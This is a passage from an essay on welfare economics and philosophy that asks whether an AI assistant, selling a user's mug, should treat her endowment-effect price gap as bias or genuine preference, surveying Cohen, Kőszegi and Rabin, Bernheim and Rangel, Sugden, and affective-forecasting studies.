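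One could also call status quo bias arbitrary. In one study, people choosing the color of a new car tended to favor whichever color the researchers had arbitrarily made the status quo. Nebel compares such preferences to Derek Parfit's example of someone who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. This person would rather have hours of agony next Tuesday than five minutes of slight pain on any other day. Parfit calls the preference arbitrary because nothing about Tuesdays counts in its favor. A subjectivist can't give that explanation, since she doesn't think that features of outcomes give people reasons. She might instead call "on a Tuesday" an artificial category. But "what I have now" seems no more artificial than "what is good for me", and it is rational to prefer what is good for oneself.

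This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to correct Ana by her own standards, at least if she would keep both prices after thinking them over. But it doesn't show that her $10 price is reasonable. Nebel favors an objective theory, on which some preferences are irrational because of what is preferred, so he needs a positive reason to prefer what one already has.

### Conserving what already exists

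Nebel finds that reason in the work of the philosopher G. A. Cohen. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. He thinks that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it has. They can also value a thing because of its special relation to them. He suggests, more briefly, that people have to accept some things as given and can't treat everything as open to improvement.

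If Cohen is right that losing a valuable thing is worse than failing to gain an equally valuable one, it can be correct to give losses extra weight. A preference for the status quo can then pass the reversal test, because a change in either direction might destroy something worth keeping. Cohen's idea is most convincing for people and relationships. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Nebel thinks that Job has reason to regret the exchange, however good the new children are.

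It is much less clear that Cohen's principle covers a mug, because he limited it to things that are valuable in themselves, and a cheap mug is mainly a means of drinking coffee. Nebel has the same doubt about the original Coca-Cola, which many Americans wanted back after the company replaced it in 1985. He thinks the principle would not support them unless the drink was also a valuable part of their culture.

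Selling a mug doesn't destroy it. If Ana takes the $7, the mug will sit on someone else's desk, and anyone who cared only about preserving it should be satisfied. The mug also exists whether it is in a shop or in Ana's kitchen, so if its existence were a reason not to give it up, that reason would apply in both frames and could not explain why she asks $5 in one and $10 in the other.

Things with a history seem to be better candidates. But Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants to maximize value can explain many cases like Cohen's by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. If Ana's mug had belonged to her grandmother, it might be worth $50 to her. She would then ask a high price even if she had put it up for sale, and we could explain that price without putting extra weight on the loss.

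Cohen's idea of valuing a thing for its relation to oneself fits Ana better. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases a theory on it. He observes that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, including things of fairly neutral value, and that breaking an attachment is painful. That pain is a reason to favor an object someone is attached to over one nobody is. Attachment would also explain why the owner's purpose matters, since a merchant has little chance to grow attached to her stock.

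Ana can also use Quigley's theory to answer the courier who lost her mug and found it a month later. Quigley thinks the disposition to conserve a thing fades gradually after the thing is gone. So Ana's attachment could have been a good reason to refuse $7 at the start, even though she was happy to keep the money a month later.

Quigley recognizes that explaining an attachment doesn't justify it. If attachments stop people from getting what is most valuable, perhaps they should try to have fewer of them. He answers that people who always look for improvements may be less happy than people who are content with what they have, even if most of the improvements succeed. His example is someone who is always ready to leave a spouse for a similar but slightly better one. An assistant that sold Ana's belongings whenever somebody offered a little more than their use was worth to her would push her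 toward that kind of life.

This argument works well for a mug that Ana has used every morning for years, but it fits poorly with the mugs in the experiments, which students had owned only briefly. The value of contentment might justify a mild reluctance to trade things away, but the sellers priced their mugs about twice as high as the choosers did. Unless people form real attachments within minutes, conservatism can account for only a small part of that gap. Nebel warns that people may give the conservative principle too much weight and use it to rationalize their preferences, and a high price for a brand-new mug could be an example.

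The philosopher Dale Dorsey has an objection that would apply even to old mugs. Nebel discusses Dorsey's example of Erin, who spent years trying to become a dancer, failed, became a painter, and changed her preferences to favor painting. Dorsey denies that this makes being a great painter better for her than being a great dancer. He thinks what is better for a person can't depend on which outcome is more likely. If so, Ana's expectation that she will keep her mug can't make keeping it better for her.

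Nebel replies that this principle is too strong, because it would also rule out counting ordinary transition costs, such as those of switching to the metric system. He also doubts that we can judge what is better for people while ignoring who they are. For example, a philosopher who wonders whether he would be better off as a great basketball player can reasonably consider his present love of philosophy. Both replies are plausible, but Ana's mug is not central to who she is, so the comparison with transition costs is more useful for her. That comparison supports her only if she would lose something beyond the mug's use by giving it up.

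### Gain-loss utility as part of welfare

Economists can describe that cost without a theory of which things are worth conserving. They often assume that the utility function that explains a person's choices also measures her welfare. If gain-loss utility is part of what she maximizes, it is also part of her welfare. By the simple formula, selling the mug for $7 costs Ana $3, because she gives up something worth $10 to her.

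Kőszegi and Rabin built their 2006 model to predict behavior, but they also wrote that including both intrinsic utility and gain-loss utility gives a more complete account of behavior and welfare than earlier formulas that considered only gains and losses. They noted that someone who finds it unpleasant to lose a mug may also care about having a mug to use the next day. This supports counting intrinsic utility, but they took it for granted that the unpleasantness was real.

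In their model, with η at 1 and λ at 3, Ana's loss is also $3. The unexpected sale leaves her 6 units of utility worse off than keeping the mug. Each unexpected dollar adds 2 units (1 for what it buys and 1 for the pleasant surprise), so another $3 would make up the difference.

The economists' version and Cohen's can imply different choices for Ana. Kőszegi and Rabin think people feel gains and losses in kinds of experience more than in particular objects. A diner who expected Chinese food feels no loss if she gets one of the Chinese dishes she thought possible, some loss if she gets an Italian meal, and a significant loss if she goes to the movies instead. Suppose someone offers Ana an identical mug and $1 in exchange for hers. She should accept if she cares only about the experience of having such a mug, because she loses nothing, but she has a reason to refuse if she values her mug as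 the particular thing it is.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, explain why losing an object might feel bad before its owner has gone without it. In this later model people care about news. A person's utility in the present period is

u = m(c) + the sum of γN over the present and all later periods,

where m(c) is the intrinsic utility of what she consumes now, N is the gain or loss from what she has just learned about a period, and γ (gamma) is the weight of news about that period. The weight is 1 for the present and may be smaller for periods further away. Parting with a mug is painful mostly because it is bad news about future mornings.

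Kőszegi and Rabin use the model to defend some choices that economists usually call mistakes. People often react to a small risk to their wealth as if it were the only risk they faced. This looks irrational if they care only about what they will eventually consume, but it can make sense if they also dislike bad news.

The timing of an offer then affects what is best for Ana. Suppose that she would use both the mug and the money at some later time, and that news about that time has weight γ. With the same η and λ as before, selling for $7 gives her

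7 + γ(7 − 15) = 7 − 8γ,

while keeping the mug gives her 5. The sale is better for her if γ is less than 1/4. More generally, her lowest acceptable price is (5 + 15γ)/(1 + γ), which is $10 if γ is 1, about $8.33 if γ is 1/2, and $7 if γ is 1/4.

So an assistant that counts gain-loss utility in full doesn't have to turn down every offer below $10. If the buyer can wait, the assistant could ask Ana today about a sale months from now, when losing the mug might be easier to accept. The 2006 model leaves out the effect of advance news, so a planned sale involves no loss in that model. It is uncertain how much early notice would help in practice, because Kőszegi and Rabin had little evidence about how the weight of news changes with time.

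Even if gain-loss utility counts as welfare, people can still make bad choices. In the 2008 model, a person may plan to spend equal amounts now and later, and then overspend now. The extra spending is a pleasant surprise, and the bad news about later spending weighs less because it is further off. She would have been better off committing to the original plan. An assistant could therefore treat all of a person's gains and losses as real and still help her stick to a budget.

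The model can't show that gain-loss utility belongs in welfare. O'Donoghue and Sprenger ask whether it should have "normative weight", and they think it natural to give it weight if it represents true feelings of pleasure and pain. Their main reason for doubt is that seemingly harmless changes in an experiment can lead people to re-code gains and losses. The gym members who offered fewer hours of work for a "trade" than for an "upgrade" are a good example.

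A supporter of the preference view can reply that a feeling may be easy to change and still matter while it lasts. A nervous passenger may calm down as soon as the pilot explains the turbulence, but she really was afraid before that. This seems right about feelings, but if a single word can move Ana's price from $10 to $5, the price she names is weak evidence of how much she would mind the loss.

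The preference view also makes it unclear how the assistant may describe the sale. If calling it an "upgrade" would prevent the feeling of loss, then on this view the assistant could make Ana $2 better off by using that word and selling for $7. Anyone who finds this manipulative has to explain what is wrong with it apart from its effect on her gains and losses. One possible answer is that the assistant should serve the preferences Ana already has rather than create more convenient ones, but it would then have to determine which frame she was in before it spoke.

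O'Donoghue and Sprenger also ask whether people correctly predict how they will feel about gains and losses. People who adapt quickly to a change may not foresee this, and so act as if their gain-loss utility were much larger than it is. Suppose Ana would get over losing the mug within a day, and the unpleasantness would be only as bad for her as losing $1. Giving up the mug would then be as bad for her as losing $6, so the assistant should sell it for $7 even if it counts her feelings in full.

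## Views that decline to choose between the two frames

An assistant that treats Ana's extra $5 as a bias sells her mug for $7, and an assistant that treats it as a preference keeps the mug. Each has to decide which of her two prices shows what the mug is worth to her. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to evaluate her options without deciding this. They follow her choices where the frames agree and leave the ranking of her options open where the frames conflict.

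Economists have two reasons for deferring to people's choices. A person's choices reveal her true objectives, and they deserve respect because they are hers, whatever their cause. Bernheim and Rangel rely on the second reason, so they don't need to assume the "inner rational agent" that Infante and colleagues criticize, or to know whether Ana's high price comes from loss aversion, attachment or a habit of bargaining.

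### How the relation P* works

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner ignores when evaluating the outcomes. Their examples include the time of the choice, the presentation of the options, and the label "status quo" on one of them. Hunger is not an ancillary condition in their sense, because it changes how good a meal is for the person who eats it.

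Ana faces the same X, a mug or $7, under two conditions. She chooses the mug when d is "she means to keep the mug" and the $7 when d is "she holds the mug for trade".

The relation P* stands for "is unambiguously chosen over". For two options x and y,

x P* y if and only if she never chooses y in any situation (X, d) where x is also available.

She doesn't have to choose x every time, because she may prefer a third option to both. The definition also covers only situations in which her choices are a suitable guide for someone else. Bernheim and Rangel call these situations the welfare-relevant domain. For example, an analyst may leave out choices that rest on a misunderstanding.

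P* can't rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa, and cocoa above tea, and someone offered Ana all three. She wouldn't choose any of them, because the drink ranked above it would also be available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she chooses something from every set of options ("no drink" can be one of the options). The same argument works for a circle of any length. So in any finite set, at least one option has nothing ranked above it, and an assistant that makes only the changes P* ranks as better can never lead Ana back to where she started.

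P* can still leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose Ana picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea when she sees them in pairs, but picks tea when she sees all three. P* then ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa. It doesn't rank tea against cocoa, because she has chosen each of them when the other was available.

By definition, P* also never overrules a choice, meaning that it never ranks another available option above the one Ana picked in a situation that counts. A relation that ranked nothing would have this property too, but P* ranks as many pairs as possible without losing it. If some other rule ranks x above y and P* does not, then Ana must have chosen y in some situation where x was available, and the rule would overrule that choice. Bernheim (2016) later showed that P* is the only relation that has no cycles, agrees with every unambiguous choice, and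 never overrules a choice that the analyst has accepted as a guide.

### Ana's unranked offers

Above $10, Ana sells the mug in both frames, so selling is better for her. Below $5, she keeps it in both frames, so keeping it is better. Between those prices, she sells it in one frame and keeps it in the other.

| Offer | Means to keep the mug | Holds the mug for trade | Ranking under P* |
|---|---|---|---|
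| $4 | Refuses | Refuses | Keeping is better |
| $7 | Refuses | Sells | None |
| $12 | Sells | Sells | Selling is better |

Bernheim and Rangel prove that when a person's choices are consistent within each frame, and she could face every set of options in every frame, P* ranks one option above another exactly when she prefers it in every frame. If Ana prefers to keep the mug in one frame and to trade it in the other, the assistant can't call a sale an improvement.

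The size of the gap depends on how loss averse Ana is. If her λ were 1.33, the median that Gächter and colleagues found in their lotteries, she would ask $6.65 for a mug she meant to keep. She would then accept $7 in either frame, and the assistant could sell the mug without deciding whether loss aversion is a bias. Bernheim and Rangel show more generally that their approach comes close to ordinary welfare economics as the inconsistencies become small.

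A missing ranking does not mean that the mug and the $7 are equally good for Ana. If they were, $7.50 would be better than the mug, because it is better than $7. But P* doesn't rank $7.50 and the mug either.

An assistant that makes more than one trade can leave Ana worse off if it treats the lack of a ranking as permission to choose either option. Suppose it sells her mug for $6 and later buys it back for $9. If Ana treats spending as an ordinary cost, P* doesn't rank the two outcomes of either trade, because both prices are between $5 and $10. Yet she ends up with the same mug and $3 less, which is worse for her in every frame. The proof that P* has no cycles doesn't rule this out, since it covers only changes that P* ranks as improvements. To avoid the loss, the assistant has to compare the result of each trade with what Ana started with as well as with what she has now.

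Bernheim would accept such a gap rather than look for Ana's true price, because he thinks she may not have one. He suspects that people don't hold a complete ranking of everything they might have. They weigh the different sides of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights can change with the context. A person may sell football tickets for no less than $50 in one frame and no less than $60 in another, with no mistake in either. Bernheim would say that using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to that person, and he wouldn't try to narrow the range.

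If he is right, the argument from invariance is somewhat weaker. Two conflicting prices show that at least one is wrong only if there is a single correct price.

### Does the loss belong to the outcome?

So far, the owner's purpose has counted as an ancillary condition, but on the preference view it can make the two sales different outcomes. Bernheim and Rangel accept that an analyst could treat almost any feature of a situation as part of the outcome. But if an analyst did this with every feature, each outcome would be available in only one situation, and nobody could use Ana's choices in one situation as a guide to any other. Broome had a similar worry about Maurice and his holidays.

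Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating conditions that concern only experience from those that concern choosing by asking what changes when somebody else makes the decision. The first kind stays the same, while the second changes because the chooser is different. For example, a planner who must give someone a red or green car can sensibly ask which one she would choose, because the color means the same to her whoever picks it.

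They illustrate the second kind of condition with a person who prefers x to y on the day she receives it, but y to x the day before. We could make her consistent by describing the options as "x, chosen by her on the day" and "x, chosen by her the day before", and likewise for y. But a planner can only offer her things chosen by the planner, so on this description he can't learn from her own choices. To learn from them, he has to treat the time of choice as ancillary and accept that her choices conflict.

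Bernheim and Rangel don't apply this test to the feeling of losing a kept good, so applying it to Ana goes beyond their argument. Suppose she meant to keep the mug and her assistant sells it for $7. If she would feel the loss as much as if she had sold it herself, the loss is part of the outcome, like the color of the car. The assistant is choosing between keeping the mug and getting $7 along with the loss of a mug she meant to keep. Ana has made the same choice herself, refusing any price below $10. Her willingness to sell a mug she holds for trade doesn't conflict with that refusal, because it concerns a different outcome. The assistant should therefore decline the $7.

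If Ana would feel the loss only when she sells the mug herself, perhaps because handing it over feels like giving in, the loss is ancillary. The options are then just a mug and $7, her choices between them conflict, and P* doesn't rank them. So the test can give the same answer as the preference view or no answer, but it can't by itself justify selling.

The loss could have both sources. Suppose $3 of Ana's extra $5 comes from being without the mug and $2 comes from making the sale. The assistant would then have a reason to accept any offer above $8, but it couldn't discover this from her prices, because she always asks $10 in the keeping frame.

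Bernheim suggests two practical ways to draw the line. If we know that a condition affects choices by confusing people, we can treat it as part of the frame. We can also ask people what they care about. Bernheim is generally wary of happiness surveys, but he thinks this question is easier because people only have to say whether something matters to them, not how much. Ana's assistant could ask whether she would mind coming home to find the mug sold.

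When neither method settles the matter, Bernheim recommends assuming that people don't care about the experience of choosing, except as it affects what they choose. His reason is that a planner can't learn from people's choices otherwise. That is a reason to use the assumption, but it isn't evidence that it's true of Ana.

### When choosing is part of the experience

Bernheim's own *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) shows how the assumption can fail. It describes a person who splits a prize equally with a partner because she would feel guilty about keeping it all. She might be happiest if someone else gave her the whole prize, since she would then feel no guilt. But a planner who copied her choices would always split it.

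Bernheim writes such a person's well-being as

u = f(x) − α[max g − g(x)],

where x is the option she chooses, f(x) is how much she enjoys it, g(x) is how virtuous it is, max g is the virtue of the best available option on that scale, and α is the weight of guilt. If α is large enough, she always picks the most virtuous option and never feels any guilt. Her choices are then perfectly consistent and reveal g, but her well-being depends only on f.

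Suppose Ana's reluctance to sell is of this kind. Keeping the mug is worth $5 to her, and selling it herself would make her feel disloyal to the friend who gave it to her, which is as bad as losing $5. Selling it for $7 would therefore be worth only $2 to her, so she would refuse every time. But if the assistant sold it and she had no part in the decision, she would get the full $7 and be $2 better off than if she had kept the mug.

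In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) ran an online experiment to test whether such differences occur. In some rounds, participants divided money between themselves and a partner. For example, they could take $2 and give the partner 50 cents, or take $4 and give the partner nothing. In other rounds, a computer picked the division. After each round, participants reported seven reactions, including guilt, pride and satisfaction with the money. The researchers estimated from participants' choices how much weight they gave each reaction, then used these weights to compare rounds.

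Participants were better off with a given division when the computer had picked it without showing them the alternative, and the difference was larger for unequal divisions. Their own choices therefore overstated how much they would want someone else to pick the equal division for them, and in some cases indicated the wrong division.

The experiment supports different advice for Ana's assistant, which could ask how she would feel if she kept the mug, if she sold it, and if she found that the assistant had sold it. Her past choices would show how much such feelings matter to her. If most of the unpleasantness came from making the sale herself, the assistant should sell, even though P* doesn't rank the two options.

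This result may not apply to mugs. The participants felt guilty about another person, while most people who sell a mug harm nobody. The computer also acted entirely on its own, whereas Ana has given her assistant permission to sell her things, so she might feel responsible for what it does. If she did, handing over the decision would remove only part of the unpleasantness.

### Which choices may the assistant discard?

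An assistant can sometimes close the gap between $5 and $10 by showing that one of Ana's prices rests on a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misperceived her options, forgot something important or wrongly predicted the consequences. In their example, American visitors to Britain know that the traffic comes from the right but look only to the left before stepping into the road, so their choice to step out isn't evidence that they want to be hit.

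Bernheim sets two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. The person must have understood her options in a way that conflicts with the information she had, and she must choose differently in a situation where she understands them correctly. The second condition matters because people sometimes make the right choice for the wrong reason.

Bernheim illustrates the method with two investments. One puts $10 into an account that pays 6 percent a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth the same, apart from rounding. If a man named Norman would pay less for the first than for the second, his choices depend on the frame. That alone doesn't show that either price is wrong, because the two descriptions might make him think about different uses of the money. But if he also fails a test on compound interest, there is good reason to discard his price for the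 first investment and keep his price for the second.

Ana's prices need the same kind of evidence. Suppose she asks $10 because she thinks the shop no longer sells these mugs, although her assistant told her last week that it still does, for $12. When the assistant reminds her, she lowers her price to $6. The assistant can then discard the $10, and selling for $7 is better for her because she would accept that price in both frames. A correction could also raise her lower price. If she asked $5 as a trader because she forgot that her other mug was broken, and asked $8 once she remembered, the assistant should turn down the $7.

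Discarding a choice never widens the gap, since it leaves fewer choices that can conflict, so it is tempting to discard too many. Bernheim criticizes a well-known study in which Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax. They treat the purchases made without such tags as mistakes, but most shoppers they surveyed leaving the store knew which taxes they had paid. The tags might have changed what shoppers thought about rather than what they knew. Similarly, an assistant can't discard Ana's $10 merely because she asks $5 when she thinks like a trader.

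Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake either. If Ana says "I wish I had sold it", she may only have changed her mind. If she says "I forgot I had three others just like it, or I would have sold it", she has identified a mistake and what she would have done without it.

If Ana wrongly predicts how the loss will feel, that could also count as a mistake, but the assistant would still have to find out what she would ask if she predicted the feeling correctly.

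### How much indecision is too much?

The obvious complaint about P* is that it gives no ranking exactly where Ana's assistant needs one. Considering more frames makes the problem worse, because a new frame can add conflicts but can't remove them. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, Ana would accept as little as $2.50 if she had expected to sell. If that choice counts too, the range without a ranking runs from $2.50 to $10.

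One remedy is to follow the choice a person makes most often. Ana means to keep her mug nearly every day of the year, so this rule would favor the $10. Bernheim and Rangel object that there is no single right way to count frames, since we can split one frame into as many variations as we like. They also object that a rare frame may be the one in which a person thinks most clearly. Ana, for example, might consider what the mug is worth to her only on the day somebody makes an offer.

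Bernheim replies to the complaint with a study of American workplace pension plans. Many workers stay with whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default, as if changing it were a great burden. In other frames, the burden might appear very small. The study found that the best default does not depend much on which frame we trust, because only workers who change their rate bear the burden, and they tend to be those for whom it already appears small.

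This shows that large inconsistencies in behavior need not lead to large disagreements about policy. It doesn't help Ana, because whether her mug should be sold for $7 depends on the disputed $5. Still, an assistant that handles many offers might rarely need to settle the dispute. If the offers for her mug were spread evenly between nothing and $20, P* would rank three-quarters of them.

The assistant still has to respond to the remaining offers, and doing nothing amounts to declining them. An assistant that does nothing whenever P* gives no ranking would keep Ana's mug at every price up to $10, just as if it had adopted the preference view. If it held the mug for her as stock to trade, the same rule would make it refuse prices she would gladly take. Bernheim thinks admitting the limits of our knowledge is more honest than hiding them behind a strong assumption. That is a good policy for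 an economist writing a report, who can publish a range. The assistant can also report a range to Ana, but it still has to either keep the mug or sell it.

### Would a model of Ana do better?

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, consider a policymaker who observes inconsistent choices by people with limited reasoning ability. They contrast a "model-less" approach, which uses only the choices, with a "model-based" approach, which also uses a theory of how people make them. They favor the model-based approach but acknowledge that it has problems too. Dalton and Ghosal also propose a model in which, under certain conditions, choices can reveal that a person is acting against her own interests.

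A model would clearly help Ana's assistant in some ways. With only a list of her past choices, the assistant couldn't predict what price she would ask for a lamp, but it could if it knew that she doubles the value of whatever she means to keep. A model can also explain a conflict that P* only records. If Ana's high price came from a rule of thumb like "never accept the first offer", the assistant would have a reason to give that price less weight.

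Bernheim and Rangel accept using models to predict choices, but dispute using them to decide what is good for a person. Bernheim's main worry is that the same model can be interpreted in several ways. He imagines a theory with two scales, in which people choose the option that scores highest on the first scale among those that pass a threshold on the second. Norman thinks the first scale measures how noticeable an option is and the second how good it is. Norma thinks the reverse. Their daughter thinks both scales measure things people want. All three predict the same choices but disagree about which choices make people better off, just as people can disagree about the λ in Ana's price.

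Bernheim also doubts that economists can easily tell which model is right. He thinks economists seldom abandon theories in behavioral economics, because supporters can adjust them to fit new results. One of his examples is reference dependence, which some economists used to explain why taxi drivers might stop work once they had earned a certain amount. This prediction assumes that drivers set a target for income. If they set a target for leisure instead, the theory usually predicts that they will work more when pay is higher.

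This criticism is a persuasive warning against trusting a formula just because it fits. It is weaker against a model supported by other evidence, and Bernheim himself accepts such a model for addiction. He and Rangel argued that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns to predict rewards, so choices made around reminders of the drug rest on faulty information. Nobody has comparable evidence that intending to keep a mug disrupts a person's judgment. Until somebody does, a model can help the assistant predict that Ana will refuse $7, but it gives little reason to overrule her.

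### Protecting Ana's opportunities

Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, starts from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. He judges an economy by the opportunities it offers people rather than by how well it satisfies their preferences, and does not try to rank Ana's outcomes. In later work, he applies the criterion to each person's set of opportunities without mentioning preferences, so Ana's two prices are no problem for him. She has more opportunity if she can either sell the mug for $7 or keep it than if she can do only one of these.

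Sugden defends this as a contractarian, someone who looks for arrangements that each person could accept from her own point of view. He argues that a person's considered preferences can't describe her point of view when she has no stable and coherent preferences, so he proposes using her considered judgments about opportunity instead. Ana may not know whether she will think of her mug next month as a possession or as something to trade, but she can judge now that she would like to be free to decide then.

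In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden says the failures of rational choice theory may be so fundamental that the best explanations of behavior will not use coherent preferences. He concluded that the case for markets need not collapse even then. In his 2004 model, rational traders compete for profits by dealing with consumers who are not rational, and the resulting economy satisfies the opportunity criterion. For example, if one trader offers Ana $7 for a mug that a collector would buy for $9, a rival can offer her $8 and still make a profit. Competition improves the offers she gets, whichever frame she is in when they arrive.

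This has some clear implications for an assistant. The assistant should tell Ana about the $7 offer and look for better ones. It shouldn't hide an offer because it thinks she would be foolish to accept, or reject one because she might regret it.

The criterion protects Ana less against an assistant that influences how she chooses. Calling the sale an "upgrade" could make her willing to accept $7 without removing any of her options. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it uses too little psychology. It examines the criterion through self-determination theory, which studies what people need in order to feel that their actions are their own. From that perspective, an assistant could leave every option open and still weaken Ana's control over the decision.

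The criterion is hardest to apply when the assistant has to act without Ana. Suppose the buyer wants an answer within the hour and she is on a plane. She loses the opportunity to keep her mug if the assistant sells, and the opportunity to have the $7 if it refuses. The assistant might preserve both by selling on condition that she can return the money and take the mug back within a week. It could also follow an instruction she left earlier, such as "sell for $8 or more", since giving it was one way of using her freedom to decide. If the buyer refuses the condition and she left no instruction, the assistant has to give up one of the opportunities on her behalf, and it can't choose which without some view of what the mug is worth to her.

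## Whether the pain of a loss counts as welfare, and how large it is

One way to form such a view is to ask how Ana would feel after losing the mug. If the extra $5 in her asking price reflects unhappiness she would actually feel, an assistant that sells the mug for $7 makes her worse off. If she would hardly notice the loss, the sale may leave her better off, whatever price she named.

Philosophers disagree about whether unhappiness counts toward welfare when only a frame causes it. Experiments could test whether Ana would be as unhappy as her price suggests, but most of the relevant research concerns gambles and income rather than goods that people keep.

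### Does a feeling count if a frame causes it?

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain, and they count a pain whatever its cause. Ana's distress at losing the mug would therefore count even if she felt it only because she had planned to keep the mug.

But hedonists give no weight to a loss that nobody feels. Suppose the mug sits at the back of a cupboard and Ana would never notice it was gone. Selling it secretly would cause her no pain, so a hedonist could object only to side effects, such as her losing trust in her assistant if she found out.

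Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Ana wanted to keep the mug, so its sale could be bad for her even if she never learned of it. Many desire theorists, however, count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, including how the loss would feel. If Ana wants to keep the mug only to avoid a pain that would never come, she would want to sell it once she knew this. If she wants to keep it for its own sake, she would still want to keep it after learning that the loss wouldn't hurt.

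Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) brought a version of hedonism back into economics by distinguishing decision utility, which explains a person's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels when it happens. They proposed measuring experience moment by moment and adding up the measurements. On this approach, Ana's $10 price shows only her decision utility. The extra $5 counts toward her welfare only if losing the mug really feels that bad.

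### Can reports of feelings measure welfare?

Bernheim doubts that people have an experienced utility to measure. At a given moment he might be worried about money, pleased by the taste of a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall feeling that combines the three. He suspects that people combine such feelings only when they have to. If so, a choice and a survey answer are both judgments that a person constructs for a purpose. Bernheim prefers to rely on choices because people make them to select what is best for themselves, which is also what a planner wants to select for them.

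Survey answers also depend on how people understand the words. In one of his examples, a woman at a party says she would be happier drinking wine but chooses soda because she has to drive home. Her answer about happiness leaves out something that matters to her. A broader question, such as one about life satisfaction, might capture it but would not settle how much weight it should get.

People may also overstate their happiness in surveys. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although they often rated past times that low. Other participants considered an unpleasant event that might happen to them. Those who predicted what they would report in a survey gave much higher ratings than those who predicted how they would feel.

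His objection about scales is the most troublesome one for Ana's case. A happiness scale has no units, so people have to decide for themselves what a 4 means, and they may use it for whatever is normal in their lives. Bernheim writes this as

reported happiness = m + u − ū,

where m is the middle of the scale, u is a person's present well-being and ū is the level she has come to expect. If a permanent change lowers u, her report falls at first. Once ū has fallen by the same amount, her report returns to m, although she is no better off than on the day of the change. People who have had a colostomy, for example, report being about as happy as anyone else, yet they are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. So if Ana's reported mood recovered a month after the sale, she might have gotten over the loss, or she might have lowered her standard.

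Bernheim also doubts that well-being consists only of sensations. He imagines a pill that gives someone all the sensations of a two-week vacation and the belief that it happened. He suspects that many people would still choose the real vacation, and sees no good reason to overrule them. Someone who wants to keep her mug, and not merely to avoid the pain of losing it, could argue that there is no good reason to overrule her either.

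Survey ratings can still be useful, even though these are good reasons not to define welfare by them. Changing standards seriously weaken comparisons across years, but they matter less when the same person gives two ratings ten minutes apart. Bernheim accepts reported feelings as evidence of what people would choose if they understood their options, and he could treat a refusal based on a faulty forecast of regret as a mistake. Evidence on how well people predict the pain of a loss is therefore useful to both him and the hedonist.

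### Do losses hurt as much as people expect?

The best-known test is *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006). An affective forecast is a prediction of one's own feelings. In the first study, 54 people played or watched a game of guessing which suit of cards a computer had ranked first. The players received $5 and played 44 rounds, which the experimenters had rigged so that each player finished $4 up or $4 down. They then rated their happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes. The other participants watched a winning or losing game and predicted how they would have felt.

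The people who made predictions expected losing $4 to change their mood more than winning $4 would. Among those who played, the winners were no happier than the losers. The losers felt much better than predicted, and the winners felt only slightly worse than predicted.

In a second study, the same people predicted their feelings and then reported them. Each of 51 students received $5 and faced a coin toss that would win them another $5 or cost them $3. The bet is favorable, but 16 of 21 people in a separate group said they would not risk $3 on it. The students expected the $3 loss to affect them more than the $5 gain, both immediately and ten minutes later. Winners felt about as happy as they had predicted, but at both times losers felt better than they had predicted.

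Kermer and colleagues also asked 27 of the students what they would be thinking about afterwards. Of the 12 who went on to lose, about 63 percent had expected to dwell on their disappointment, but only 29 percent reported doing so. About 42 percent had expected to think about the $2 they would still have, and 75 percent did, so they had failed to foresee how easily they would console themselves.

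The studies are small, and only 25 people played in the first one, so finding no difference between winners and losers is weak evidence that there was none. The gap between predictions and experience is better supported, because it appeared in both studies. Kermer and colleagues acknowledge that their $5 gift gave losers an easy way to console themselves, and that large losses may hurt more than large gains please, but they expect people to overestimate the pain even then. Ana would also have $7 in place of her mug as a consolation.

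*Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* (Merkle, 2019) found a similar result with larger sums of money. It analyzed a survey of investors at a large British bank between 2008 and 2010, when their portfolios often rose and fell. The investors rated both the returns they expected and the returns they had received. They reacted about 2.2 times as strongly to expected losses as to expected gains, but only about 1.2 times as strongly to experienced losses as to experienced gains. Merkle concludes that the loss aversion people show in advance is partly or wholly a forecasting error.

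The error extends beyond money. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe an "impact bias", a tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long future events will affect one's feelings, which researchers have found in many populations. A review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) also reports that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss averse they are when they choose. If that holds for objects, an assistant can learn little from Ana's high asking price about whether she would suffer more than someone who asked less.

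### How the rating scale changes the answer

Experiments on feelings have produced mixed results, partly because researchers ask about feelings in different ways. McGraw, Larsen and colleagues (2010) argue in *Comparing Gains and Losses* that people using a scale from very bad to very good judge a loss against other losses and a gain against other gains. Ratings of −3 and +3 may then stand for feelings of different strength, much as a "large" mouse and a "large" dog differ in size.

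In one experiment, people imagined a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $200. They rated the two outcomes almost equally far from zero on a scale from bad to good. But when asked to compare the two feelings directly, most said the loss would be more intense. McGraw and colleagues prefer these direct comparisons because they better predicted whether people would accept the gamble.

But an answer can predict choices well without being a good measure of experience. If people turn down gambles because they expect losses to hurt, their expectations will predict their choices whether or not the losses do hurt. The experiment measured only imagined feelings, so it cannot rule out that people forecast their feelings badly.

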